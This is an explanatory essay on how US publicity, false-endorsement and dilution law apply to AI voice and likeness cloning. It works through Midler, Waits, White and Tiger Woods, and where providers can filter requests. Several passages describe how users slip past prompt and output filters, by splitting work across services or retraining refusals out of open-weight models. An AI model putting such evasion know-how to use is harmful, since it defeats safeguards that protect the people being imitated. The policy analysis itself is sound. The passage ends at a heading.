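# Can publicity and dilution law stop generative models from imitating real people?

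## What the law protects and where a generator can be stopped

In American law, the right of publicity and trademark dilution both let someone stop others from trading on an identity. The right of publicity, which exists mostly under state law, gives a person control over the commercial use of their name, image, voice or likeness. Dilution law protects the owners of famous trademarks, so it helps a person only where some part of their identity also works as a trademark. A related federal claim, false endorsement, covers uses that mislead people into thinking someone sponsors or approves a product. All three are older than generative AI, and courts worked out much of their content in advertising disputes, such as those over look-alike models and sound-alike singers.

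Generative models produce images, audio, video or text on request, and some can imitate a particular person well enough to fool an audience. In April 2023 a song called "Heart on My Sleeve", with vocals that passed for the singers Drake and The Weeknd, drew more than fifteen million views on social media. Neither man knew about it before its release. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), calls such imitations digital replicas, which it defines as videos, images or audio recordings that have been digitally created or manipulated so that they realistically but falsely depict a person.

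Copyright is of limited use here because it protects a particular recording or photograph, but not the voice or face in it. YouTube removed "Heart on My Sleeve" over an alleged copyright violation, but the Congressional Research Service noted in *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024) that the problem was an unlicensed sample from another recording, not the imitation of Drake's voice.

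### The three legal claims

The phrase "right of publicity" dates from 1953, when a federal appeals court in New York decided a dispute between two companies that both wanted to use baseball players' photographs to sell their products. The court held that a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, separate from any right to be left alone. New York's highest court later held that the state has no such judge-made right, so the ruling is no longer good law there. Other states adopted the idea in different forms, and counts of how many have done so vary. The Congressional Research Service cited a count of 35 as of 2020. The Copyright Office named Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina as states with neither a statute nor a judge-made right, while Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that all fifty have some form of it. The counts probably differ because some include an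 older privacy claim, appropriation of name or likeness, which covers much of the same ground but treats the injury as one to dignity and peace of mind.

California has both a statutory and a judge-made right of publicity. Section 3344 of the California Civil Code applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell something, without prior consent. The violator owes the greater of $750 or the actual damages, plus the profits from the use. The statute exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* reads "voice" in the statute as the person's actual voice, not an imitation, which leaves sound-alikes to the judge-made right.

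That judge-made right has four elements, which the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman lists on the *California* page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity: the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, did so to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise", had no consent, and caused injury. Courts have read "identity" broadly. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed a claim by the game-show hostess Vanna White over an advertisement that showed a robot in a long gown and blonde hair turning large letters on a game-show set. The advertisement used neither her name nor her picture, but the court found it enough that the robot called her to mind.

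New York's law is narrower. Under section 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, a person can sue when someone uses their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice within the state for advertising or trade without written consent. Many New York courts have held that films, books and other expressive works fall outside "trade", though the *New York* page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity also lists decisions that went the other way.

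A plaintiff generally doesn't have to be famous to bring a publicity claim. New York has no celebrity requirement. California probably has none either, although its courts disagree about whether a living person's identity must have commercial value, and some judges have reasoned that the defendant's decision to use it proves that it does. The plaintiff also doesn't have to show that anyone was fooled. An advertiser who prints "this singer has no connection with us" under a singer's face may still be liable, because the wrong is the unlicensed use.

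Free speech is the main limit on this protection. California courts ask whether a work transforms the person or merely reproduces them. They found that T-shirts with a drawing of the Three Stooges were not transformative, but that a comic book with altered versions of two real musicians was. Rothman calls the results of this test unpredictable. A faithful portrayal also tends to fare worse under it than a distorted one, which is a disadvantage for realistic generators.

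States also disagree about what to protect beyond a person's face and recorded voice. Indiana protects gestures and mannerisms, and the Congressional Research Service found that state laws differ on whether they cover vocal imitations and vocal styles. The Copyright Office recommended a new federal law on digital replicas but advised Congress to leave artistic style out of it for now. Byte Back counts eight states that have passed statutes specifically on AI-made replicas, and a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, cleared a Senate committee in June 2026.

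A false endorsement claim, by contrast, depends on likely confusion. It arises under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute (15 U.S.C. § 1125(a)). The plaintiff must show that someone, in connection with goods or services, used a word, name, symbol or other device in commerce in a way likely to cause confusion about affiliation, connection, sponsorship or approval. In 2023 the actor Tom Hanks warned his fans about an AI replica of him that was advertising a dental plan, and the Congressional Research Service treats that as a plausible case of both false endorsement and a publicity violation. The statute allows anyone who is likely to suffer damage to sue, but some courts have understandably let only recognisable people do so, because consumers cannot mistake a stranger's face for an endorsement. The Copyright Office expected many individuals, including performers,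 to have trouble proving confusion.

Trademark dilution law protects the mark itself. Only the owner of a famous mark may sue, meaning one that the general consuming public of the United States widely recognises as showing where goods or services come from. The harm is either blurring, where a similar mark weakens the famous one's distinctiveness, or tarnishment, where the association damages its reputation. The owner need not prove confusion, competition or economic loss. The claim does not cover news reporting, noncommercial use, or parody or criticism that does not serve as the defendant's own brand. The usual remedy is an injunction, and money is available only against a defendant who acted wilfully.

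A person who wants to sue for dilution must first have a mark, which is difficult. In a 1981 case about an Elvis Presley impersonator, a New Jersey federal court thought Presley's likeness in general was too broad to be a mark, but that a picture of him singing into a microphone in one of his jumpsuits would probably count as one. Moldawer, in *From Now to Eternity*, describes publicity rights and dilution as sister doctrines. Neither claim depends on a deceived customer, but the two differ in whom they protect.

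| | Right of publicity | False endorsement | Trademark dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | The person; in many states anyone | A person likely to suffer damage | The owner of a famous mark |
| Main thing to prove | Use of identity without consent | Misleading use about sponsorship or approval | Likely blurring or tarnishment of the mark |
| Confusion | Not needed | Needed, as a likelihood | Not needed |
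| Fame | Usually not needed | Some courts ask for recognisability | Needed, nationwide |
| Commercial use | Usually needed; states vary | Needed | Needed |

"Market dilution", a phrase from copyright suits over AI training, is a different idea. It means the harm to authors when a model can produce large numbers of competing works, none of which copies theirs, as the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) explains. In November 2026, it was still disputed whether this harm counts in copyright law. That month, Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) described a brief by the Authors Alliance, a writers' group, opposing the idea.

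### Where someone can intervene

These claims mostly concern what somebody does with an imitation. The California and New York statutes cover the use of a voice or face to sell things, and the Copyright Office wanted liability under its proposed federal law to begin with distribution, not creation alone. Such rules are easier to apply to an advertiser than to the company whose software made the voice, since that company often has no part in the advertisement. Courts have applied ordinary aiding and abetting rules to publicity claims, so a helper is liable if it knew of the illegal act and gave substantial assistance. California newspapers and broadcasters that run an offending advertisement are liable only if they knew the use was unauthorised.

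A technical control can act earlier, before anyone has published anything. The degree of control depends on where the model runs. A hosted generator runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the provider sees each request and can block it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set in training that determine what the model produces. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) explain in *Deepfakes on Demand* that users can then run and modify the model on a local device without the developer's oversight.

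For a hosted generator, someone can intervene at the training data, the prompt, the output or the publication of the result. For an open-weight model on the user's own computer, the prompt and the output drop out, and the site that hosts the download takes their place. (A company can of course run an open-weight model on its own servers and offer it as a service. That service then has the same controls as any other hosted generator, but only over its own customers.)

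**Training data.** Developers of both kinds of model can leave out photographs or recordings of identifiable people, or remove the names attached to them, so that the model does not learn to connect a name with a face or voice. This is a blunt measure, since famous people appear all over the internet. It also does not protect people when a user supplies the missing material, such as the recording that voice-cloning services commonly work from.

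A prompt filter checks a request before generation and can block or rewrite it. The simplest version compares the words with a list of names. This takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it misses nicknames and descriptions, and it can flag an ordinary user who shares a celebrity's name. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. A refusal is any decision by a model or a service not to carry out a request, whatever the mechanism.

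**Output.** An output filter checks the image or recording after the model has made it. It might compare a face or voice with stored examples of people the provider has chosen to protect, and so catch a likeness even when the user didn't name the person. Those examples are much easier to collect for a pop star than for a private person. Hawkins and colleagues credit output filters with making non-consensual images harder to produce on closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. The filters are often ineffective on local copies because the user can run the model without them. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the downloaded copy, but the user can train them away.

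**Adapters** are the main reason why careful selection of training data does not by itself stop open-weight models from imitating real people. An adapter is a small add-on file that teaches an existing model a new subject, such as a particular person. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose a layer's parameters form a grid *W* of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* frozen and adds to it the product *BA* of two thin grids, for example one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Training then sets only about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original, and the resulting file is small enough to share easily. Hawkins and colleagues found that an adapter for a specific person can take as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. A hobbyist with a good home computer could therefore make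 one even if the developer had removed every photograph of that person from the original training data.

**Hosting site.** Most people who want an adapter download one from a site where other users share their files. Hawkins and colleagues studied two such sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, and identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants meant to depict identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, and together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions and never ran the models, so the figures show what uploaders offered and how often it was downloaded, not how many images people generated. The figures also exclude privately shared files. A hosting site can delete a file or refuse to list it, which cuts off new downloads from that site, but copies already on users' computers keep working.

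Social networks, streaming services, broadcasters and advertising companies can refuse to publish an imitation or remove it later, whichever kind of model produced it. The law is easiest to apply at publication because the use is visible, including the product, the audience and perhaps a caption saying that the clip is a joke. But by then the recording already exists, and a user whose clip is removed from one platform can try another.

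### Four test requests

Whether a legal test could work as a rule for software depends on what the software can find out, and that is easier to see with examples. Suppose that a generator receives these four requests:

1. A bank advertisement in the voice of a singer whom the user names.
2. A song by an unnamed "gravelly-voiced blues singer".
3. A satirical sketch of a sitting senator.
4. A clone of a private person's voice, made from a recording that the user uploads.

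The request for the bank advertisement includes the singer's name and a plainly commercial purpose, but it doesn't show whether the singer has a contract with the bank. The request for the blues song includes no name, so the user may have one well-known performer in mind or only a kind of sound. The senator in the sketch is easy to identify, but "satirical" is the user's description of a sketch that doesn't exist yet.

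For the voice clone, the provider has only a sound file and whatever the user types with it. The speaker will not be on any list of famous names, and the provider cannot tell from the file alone whether the voice belongs to the user or to someone who has never heard of the service.

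## Midler and Waits: advertisements with imitated voices

American law on sound-alikes rests largely on two rulings of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In both cases, an advertising agency wanted a particular singer's voice and hired someone else to copy it. The judges had plenty of evidence of what each agency wanted, but such evidence is usually missing when a generative model produces the voice.

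### Bette Midler and the Ford commercials

In 1985 Ford and its agency, Young & Rubicam, advertised the Lincoln Mercury with nineteen television commercials set to popular songs of the seventies. The agency tried to hire the original singers but failed in ten cases, including Bette Midler's, and used sound-alikes instead. Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, recorded that the agency had persuaded Ford to accept the idea by playing Midler's 1973 recording of "Do You Want To Dance". It then telephoned her manager, who asked whether this was for a commercial and declined when told it was.

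Young & Rubicam then approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. The agency played her the record and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record", leaving out a few "aahs". Many of Hedwig's friends thought Midler was singing in the commercial, as did a personal manager in the entertainment business who had no connection to Midler. The agency had a licence for the song from the copyright holder, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

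The trial judge likened the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief", but knew of no legal rule against imitating a voice and ruled for them without a trial. The appeals court reversed. It agreed that Midler could not rely on copyright, because nobody can copyright a voice, or on section 3344 of the California Civil Code, because the voice on the recording was Hedwig's. That left the judge-made right of publicity, which the court had already applied to a racing driver whose car appeared in a cigarette commercial. His face was not visible, but some viewers recognised the car's markings and assumed he was endorsing the brand. Noonan reasoned that a voice identifies a person better than the markings on a car. He also asked why the agency would go to such trouble to copy Midler's voice if the voice was worth nothing to it.

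The court held that a seller commits a tort (a civil wrong) in California when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The holding is narrow, and Noonan said that it did not cover every imitation of a voice in advertising. The court sent the case back for trial without setting damages, but it said that the value of what the defendants took was what the market would have paid Midler to sing the commercial herself.

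### Tom Waits and the Doritos commercial

Three months after that ruling, the agency Tracy-Locke recorded a radio commercial for a new Frito-Lay snack, SalsaRio Doritos. The agency modeled the commercial on "Step Right Up", a 1976 Tom Waits song that mocks salesmen by stringing together absurd sales pitches. Waits has a raspy voice and had said publicly for years that musicians should not do commercials.

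The agency first tried a respected singer with a deep, bluesy voice, but executives at both companies disliked the result. It then auditioned singers with gravelly voices, including Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. Boochever (1992) wrote in *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* that the commercial's musical director warned Carter he would probably lose the job because he sounded too much like Waits, but Carter was hired.

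At the recording session the agency's executive producer, David Brenner, worried about the law and asked Carter to tone the imitation down, but neither the client nor the creative team liked that version. Brenner knew Waits's views on commercials because he had once offered him one for Diet Coke, and "you never heard anybody say no so fast in your life". As a precaution he recorded an alternative with another singer. On the day of release Robert Grossman, the executive in charge of the account, phoned the agency's lawyer and told him that the commercial tried to capture the feeling of Waits's music, but not how closely the singer matched Waits. The lawyer thought a lawsuit was a real risk but would fail, because the law does not protect a singer's style. Grossman then played Frito-Lay both versions, explained the risk, recommended Carter's and promised to cover any losses, and Frito-Lay chose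 Carter's version.

The commercial ran in September and October 1988 on more than 250 stations. Waits heard it while appearing on a Los Angeles radio programme and sued in November. In 1990 a jury found for him on both his claims, false endorsement and violation of his right of publicity.

| Award | Amount | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of his services | $100,000 | Upheld |
| Injury to his peace, happiness and feelings | $200,000 | Upheld |
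| Injury to his goodwill and future publicity value | $75,000 | Upheld |
| Punitive damages, Tracy-Locke | $1,500,000 | Upheld |
| Punitive damages, Frito-Lay | $500,000 | Upheld |
| False endorsement | $100,000 | Struck out as a second payment for the same services |

The appeals court also upheld an award of Waits's legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the result stand. According to Adweek's *T-L/DDB Case May Impact National Ads*, the agency's insurer was to pay the $2.5 million.

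About 84 per cent of the damages that survived the appeal were punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice. The jury could find malice because the agency's staff knew about the Midler ruling, discussed the danger and went ahead. If Tracy-Locke had hired a gravelly singer without knowing of Waits, it would have owed nothing under this rule for the same recording.

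### Vanna White and the robot

The game-show hostess Vanna White sued over a robot advertisement for Samsung video recorders. Its caption was "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D.", and the joke was that the recorder would still be in use long after a machine had taken over White's job. Other advertisements in the series featured celebrities who had agreed to appear and been paid. White had not agreed and was not paid, although the defendants called it the "Vanna White" ad.

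White lost on section 3344, because a robot with mechanical features is not her "likeness". In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, Goodwin (1992) wrote for a two-to-one majority that, under the judge-made right of publicity, the method of evoking someone does not matter. He argued that a list of nine forbidden methods "merely challenges the clever advertising strategist to come up with the tenth". He imagined a bald, dark-skinned robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking with its tongue out. Each detail means little alone, but together they would have made anyone who followed basketball at the time think of Michael Jordan.

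White's false endorsement claim also survived, though the court stressed that its ruling depended on the peculiar facts of the case and that a jury still had to decide the claim. One of those facts was that other ads in the series featured paid celebrities, so readers might assume that White had been paid too. The defendants' parody defense failed because this was a real advertisement, mainly meant to sell the recorder.

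The full court declined Samsung's request to rehear the case. Kozinski (1993), in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, dissented, joined by two other judges, arguing that "it's now a tort for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity". He pointed out that the game-show set identified White, so a monkey in a wig would have worked as well as the robot, and the majority had in effect given her a right over her job. He also worried that under so broad a rule, an advertiser would owe money if a commercial made in Florida happened to remind viewers in Reno of a local newsreader the advertiser had never heard of. And he saw no clear line between Samsung's spoof and one on *Saturday Night Live*, which also uses famous people to make money.

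Kozinski lost the vote, but his objection matters for anyone designing a filter. Software can at least try to apply the limits of the sound-alike rule, but the White ruling protects whatever brings a person to mind, which can be almost anything.

### The parts of the test as filter rules

The judge in Waits's trial told the jury that a voice is distinctive if it is distinguishable from those of other singers and has qualities that identify it with one of them. Software can approximate this test fairly well, mostly by checking a model's output. Speaker-recognition systems turn a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two recordings of one person give similar embeddings. A provider could store an embedding for each protected singer, score each new recording's similarity to each of them, and block the recording if any score exceeds a threshold. It could also measure distinctiveness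 in advance by comparing each protected singer's embedding with those of other singers. If dozens of working singers score almost as high as the protected one, the voice is probably not distinctive enough to filter.

Choosing the threshold *t* is partly a legal decision. The judge told the jury that reminding listeners of Waits was not enough, and that people who knew his voice had to have believed he was singing. A filter based on that instruction would need a high threshold. The appeals court noted that the instruction in effect made confusion a requirement, and expressly left open whether it was correct. Under the White ruling, bringing the person to mind can be enough, so a filter based on that ruling would need a much lower threshold and would block far more.

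Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes when it makes billions of comparisons. Suppose a music service produces a million songs a day and compares each with 5,000 protected voices, for a total of five billion comparisons. If only one comparison in a million gives a false match, the filter wrongly stops about 5,000 songs a day.

Frito-Lay's experts testified at trial that whether listeners recognise a singer depends partly on what they expect to hear, and that a similar style makes recognition more likely. The court saw no legal significance in this, but it matters for software. A listener who hears a growled list of sales pitches may think of Waits even if the voice only roughly resembles his. A filter that compares only voices would miss that case, while one that also scores phrasing and mood would catch it but would also block much lawful imitation of style.

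**Widely known.** The defendants asked for a jury instruction that a singer is not widely known if only his own fans recognise him. The trial judge refused, and defined the term as known to a large number of people over a relatively large area. The appeals court agreed, since the narrower wording would have excluded many popular singers who were not superstars. This is the easiest of the four parts to check automatically, because a provider can list widely known singers before anyone types a request. It could base the list on sales, streaming figures, tours and press coverage, and update it each year. The list would have to include many singers who are not superstars, because Waits had never been one, and a filter for the hundred biggest names would have let an imitation of his voice through.

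**Deliberately imitated.** A singer's name in the prompt or an uploaded recording of the singer is good evidence of deliberate imitation. If Young & Rubicam had typed its instructions to Hedwig into a hosted generator, a simple name filter would have caught them.

Tracy-Locke's conduct is harder to catch. The agency auditioned several gravelly singers and picked the one who sounded most like Waits. A user can do the same without naming Waits in any prompt, by asking for a "raspy, late-night voice", generating fifty versions and keeping the closest. The imitation becomes deliberate when the user picks a version, which may happen in an editing program on the user's own computer. An output filter would still catch the closest versions if Waits were on its list, but it would detect only the resemblance, not the user's intent.

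The prompt or the output sometimes shows that an imitation is meant **to sell a product**. A user may ask for a thirty-second spot for a named bank, or the output may contain a sales pitch, as when Carter sang "try 'em, buy 'em". But a filter that looked for sales talk would also flag "Step Right Up", which is almost entirely sales talk but sells nothing. It would miss Hedwig's recording for the Ford commercial, because she sang a cover of a love song with no product in it, and the car came in only when the agency put her recording into the commercial.

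The claim also requires a lack of consent, which nobody disputed in these two cases. Young & Rubicam had a valid licence for the song, but the licence gave it no right to imitate Midler's voice. A provider that accepted a music licence as proof of permission to imitate the singer would make the same mistake.

The test also leaves some things unprotected, and a filter should not block them. Nancy Sinatra sued the tyre company Goodyear over a commercial that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'". She lost because she claimed rights in the song and its arrangement, which the defendants had licensed. WIPO's *In the Courts* (2007) groups her with Astrud Gilberto, another singer who failed where Waits succeeded, and mentions the worry that such rights would let singers sue people who had licensed every known copyright in a work. A rule that blocked any new recording of a singer's best-known song,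 regardless of whose voice was on it, would therefore go further than the law does.

### The four requests

The provider can check the four test requests against the sound-alike rule when the prompt arrives, with these results:

| Request | Distinctive, widely known voice | Deliberate imitation | To sell a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank advertisement, named singer | Yes, if the singer is on the provider's list | Yes | Yes |
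| "Gravelly-voiced blues singer" | Unknown until the output exists | Unknown | Unknown |
| Satirical sketch of a senator | Perhaps, but a senator is not a professional singer | Yes | No, if the user is telling the truth |
| Private person's uploaded voice | No | Yes | Unknown |

The bank advertisement is very close to what Young & Rubicam did. The prompt contains everything the rule requires except the absence of consent, so the provider's best course is to refuse unless the user shows that the singer agreed. Putting that burden on the user seems fair, because a bank that has hired the singer can produce the contract. But the user can leave out the bank and ask for "a love song in the voice of" the same singer, and the provider could not tell from that prompt that the song was meant for an advertisement. A provider that refuses only advertisements will miss this request, while one that refuses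 every request for a named singer's voice will also turn away fans, comedians and people making a birthday present, none of whom break the Midler rule.

A court would probably allow the blues request. In the Waits trial both sides accepted that nobody owns a style, and there are many gravelly blues singers. If a user wants only that kind of sound, there is no deliberate imitation and perhaps no product either. If the first result happens to sound very close to Waits, the provider's output filter can discard it and the model can generate another, which delays the user, who never asked for Waits, by a few seconds. Because a false match does so little harm, the provider can use a lower threshold here than it would for outright refusals. This wouldn't work if the model had learned the style largely from one man's records and returned his voice every time. The provider would then have a problem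 with its training data, and the dispute might look more like the claims against Suno over artists' names as prompts.

A filter that checks only names and voices would wrongly flag the senator sketch. The imitation is deliberate and the voice may be familiar to millions, but nobody is selling anything. Noonan wrote that a use whose purpose is "informative or cultural" is immune, and satire of a politician seems a clear example. But if a mattress company later bought the clip and added its logo, Samsung's case suggests that calling it a parody would not protect the company, even though the provider's output was the same in both cases.

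The sound-alike rule does not protect the speaker in the uploaded recording, who is neither a singer nor widely known. This is a large gap, because an unknown person's voice is easy to clone and nobody will recognise it in time to complain. Other laws partly fill it. New York's statute, for instance, covers voice and has no fame requirement. One issue in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a suit against a company that sold cloned voices, is whether a computer-made copy counts as the person's own voice, which Hedwig's imitation of Midler did not. The provider's best check here is for consent. It can ask the speaker to read aloud a randomly chosen sentence and compare that recording with the upload. This check needs no list of famous people, so it also protects unknown speakers.

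### Intent and purpose

The outcomes in Midler and Waits depended mostly on deliberate imitation and commercial purpose, and the evidence of both came from the people involved. It included the call to Midler's manager, what the agency told Hedwig, Carter's account of the warnings, Brenner's memory of the Diet Coke offer, and the alternative tape that Frito-Lay turned down. Listeners could hear very little of this in either commercial. The same recording could be an innocent resemblance or a deliberate one, depending on conversations that took place elsewhere, and a generator normally receives only a few lines of text.

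But a hosted provider sees more than a few lines. It has the names people type and the recordings they upload, and it can check the script for a brand or a price. It may know that the account belongs to an advertising agency, that the user asked for exactly thirty seconds, or that the same person generated forty versions and kept asking for something rougher. As people hand whole projects to AI agents, one service may also see the client's brief, the song, the video and the finished advertisement. An agent running Ford's campaign would have had information about the car, Midler's record and her manager's refusal, which is about as much as the court knew.

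This is a good reply for careless users and those who do everything on one service. It is weaker for anyone trying to get past a filter, who can make the vocal on one service and the video on another. Asking users about their intentions is not much better, as Grossman's call to his own agency's lawyer illustrates. He needed a favourable opinion, so he described the feeling of the music and left out the resemblance. A user filling in a box marked "purpose" has less reason to be frank than he did. Providers also sell access through programming interfaces, where the request comes from another company's software and may contain only the words to be sung.

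A helper's liability for a publicity violation depends on what it knew. If a provider's system flags a request as a probable fake endorsement and the provider carries it out anyway, the flag is evidence against the provider. That is a reason to act on the flags, but unfortunately it may also give a cautious company a reason not to look for these signs.

### An AI-made advertisement: James v. PlayVision

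None of this affects the old rule when the plaintiff sues the advertiser. On 17 November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, which runs a sports-betting research app called Bron, and its two co-founders, Anish Gupta and Marc Zoghby, in federal court in Manhattan. CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reported that he accuses the app's makers of deliberately violating his publicity rights and trademarks by choosing the name and by marketing the app with AI-generated images of him.

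Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) reports the complaint's allegations. The advertisement showed a figure resembling James scrolling through the app in a locker room. The figure had his tattoos and voice and wore his number 23 jersey with "Bron" on it. James wants damages, the money the defendants earned, and an order stopping the company from using his name. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and PlayVision may have an answer to the allegations.

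If the allegations are true, the case is easier than Midler's. James is not a singer, so the sound-alike rule does not strictly apply, but the ordinary right of publicity covers a recognisable face and voice in an advertisement. The figure is using the product, so the purpose is plain. It is hard to see how James's tattoos, number and nickname could all have appeared by chance, so nobody needs to reconstruct a prompt to show intent. Part of the dispute is also outside any generator's control, since a perfect output filter would not have stopped a company from calling its app Bron.

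The harm also resembles Waits's. The Japanese sports site Qoly reported in *AIの偽レブロンが賭けアプリを宣伝……レブロンがスポーツ賭け情報アプリ運営会社を提訴へ* (2026) that one line spoken by the AI figure suggested betting of a kind the league forbids its players. Waits recovered $200,000 for his distress at an advertisement that made him look like a hypocrite, and James could argue that this advertisement made him appear to break league rules.

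A lawsuit can only follow the publication of an imitation. The video drew about a million views on the social network X within a day, according to EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026), and it was gone before James filed. If PlayVision used a hosted generator, a filter that recognised his name in the prompt or his face in the output might have prevented the advertisement. With an open-weight model, James would still have had the same claim against PlayVision, because the company put its own product in the video.

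## Tiger Woods and Matthew McConaughey: dilution applied to a person

Midler and Waits won because they could prove what an advertising agency had intended, which software can rarely determine. A trademark dilution rule looks easier to automate because the owner of a famous mark doesn't have to prove consumer confusion, and the defendant's intent is only one factor a court may weigh. In principle, a provider could list famous marks and block anything that resembles them too closely.

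Dilution law protects marks, and it is far from clear that a person can be one. Tiger Woods's company lost a dilution claim in 2003 largely for that reason. Matthew McConaughey, Taylor Swift and other celebrities are now trying to get around the problem by registering short recordings of themselves as trademarks.

### The elements of dilution

The federal dilution rule is section 43(c) of the Lanham Act. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.32 Trademark Dilution (15 U.S.C. § 1125(c))*, a guide for instructing juries, the owner must show that the mark is famous and distinctive, that the defendant is using it in commerce, that the defendant began doing so after the mark became famous, and that the use is likely to blur or tarnish the mark.

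In dilution law, a mark is famous if people nationwide recognise it as a sign of where goods or services come from. Under the U.S. Code, a court may consider how long and how widely the owner or others have advertised the mark, how much the owner sells under it, how many people recognise it, and whether it is on the federal register. A very famous person may therefore not own a famous mark. Nearly every American adult would recognise a photograph of a recent president, but few would conclude that he had made a mug with that photograph on it.

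Under the timing rule, a voice-cloning service that began imitating a singer in 2023 could argue that it started before her spoken greeting became famous as a mark. She would reply that each new advertisement is a new use. It isn't obvious who would win.

To decide whether blurring is likely, a court may weigh six factors. Suppose that a singer has opened every advertisement for ten years with the same spoken greeting, and a company launches a meditation app that opens with an AI clone of it:

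| Factor | The singer's greeting and the app |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the two marks | Very high, since the words and the voice are the same |
| Distinctiveness of the famous mark | High if the greeting includes her name, lower if it is a stock phrase |
| Whether the owner is nearly the only user | Yes, unless fans and impressionists have already spread it widely |
| How widely people recognise the mark | A survey can measure this |
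| Whether the defendant intended an association | Yes, if someone at the company typed her name into a generator |
| Whether people actually make the association | Very likely |

This is about as strong as a dilution claim over a voice could be, because the singer has made one sound her brand and the app uses a copy of that sound as its own brand.

Congress supplied no list of factors for tarnishment, but a clone in a pornographic video is an obvious candidate. To get damages, an owner must prove that the defendant wilfully intended to trade on the mark's recognition in a blurring case, or to harm its reputation in a tarnishment case. A swindler who clones a star's voice to sell fake cookware relies on her good reputation, so the star may be unable to prove the intent required for tarnishment damages.

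The statute excludes news, noncommercial use and fair use, and fair use includes comparative advertising, parody and criticism. The statute also excludes "facilitation" of someone else's fair use, which the provider of a generator might rely on when a user makes a parody with its tool.

### Tiger Woods and the painting

Woods won the 1997 Masters golf tournament by a record twelve strokes, and the next year the sports artist Rick Rush painted the victory. *The Masters of Augusta* shows Woods three times in the foreground, once finishing his swing and twice crouching over putts. Two caddies stand beside him, and six famous golfers of the past look down from a blue background. Rush's publisher, Jireh, issued 250 large prints at $700 each and 5,000 small ones at $100. The words "Tiger Woods" appeared under the flap of the print's envelope and twice in the accompanying text, but not on the picture.

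ETW, the company that licenses Woods's name and image, had registered TIGER WOODS as a trademark for art prints and similar goods. It sued Jireh for trademark infringement, dilution, false endorsement and violation of Woods's right of publicity. The district judge ruled for Jireh without a trial. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, upheld the ruling by two votes to one in *ETW Corp. v. Jireh Publishing, Inc.* (2003).

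Judge Graham, writing for the majority, held that Jireh had used the registered name in good faith and only to describe what was in the picture, which is a fair use. ETW also claimed trademark rights in Woods's appearance, although it had registered no image of him. Graham thought accepting this claim would make Woods "a walking, talking trademark". Countless photographers and painters had made pictures of Woods, and no reasonable person could believe that they all came from him. Graham's general rule was that nobody's appearance can serve as a trademark.

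He made an exception for a single picture, which can become a mark if its owner uses it consistently on particular goods, as a court had found likely for the image of Elvis Presley singing in a jumpsuit. ETW had no such picture, because the pictures of Woods it gave the court were all different.

Graham dealt with dilution in a footnote. He reasoned that nobody could dilute Woods's likeness because it was not a mark, and that fair use defeated the claim over Woods's name. In 2003 a mark's owner had to prove that dilution had already happened, under *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue*, a Supreme Court ruling from earlier that year (headnote on FindLaw). In 2006 Congress rewrote the section in *109th Congress Public Law 312*, and an owner now has to show only that dilution is likely. The change would probably not have helped Woods, because a plaintiff still needs a mark.

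Judge Clay dissented, relying heavily on a survey in which ETW's researchers gave people the print and asked whether Woods had "an affiliation or connection" with it, or had approved or sponsored it. Sixty-two per cent said yes, 11 per cent said no and 27 per cent didn't know. Clay argued that if buyers think Woods is connected with the print, his image is acting as a trademark, and a jury should decide the case. He also noted that Nike sold an authorised poster of Woods in what he considered a nearly identical pose.

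Graham's criticism of the survey seems fair. A man is connected with a picture of himself in an ordinary sense, and the researchers asked no control question to separate that sense from sponsorship. They also left out the envelope, which prominently displayed Rush's name. But Clay's argument does not depend on this survey, and his argument would help anyone suing over an AI clone. If confusion is enough to show that a likeness works as a mark, a more convincing clone gives the plaintiff better evidence that she has a mark, whereas Graham's rule requires her to have built the mark beforehand.

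The majority also held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the painting. For false endorsement, Graham applied the Rogers test, which comes from a 1989 case in which the dancer Ginger Rogers sued over the film *Ginger and Fred*. The test allows an artistic work to use a celebrity's identity if the use is relevant to the work and does not explicitly mislead people about its source or content. For the right of publicity, he weighed the painting's creative and informational content against the damage to Woods's market. He thought the damage negligible, since Woods earned a great deal from golf and could still sell endorsements.

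### One painting and the transformative-use test

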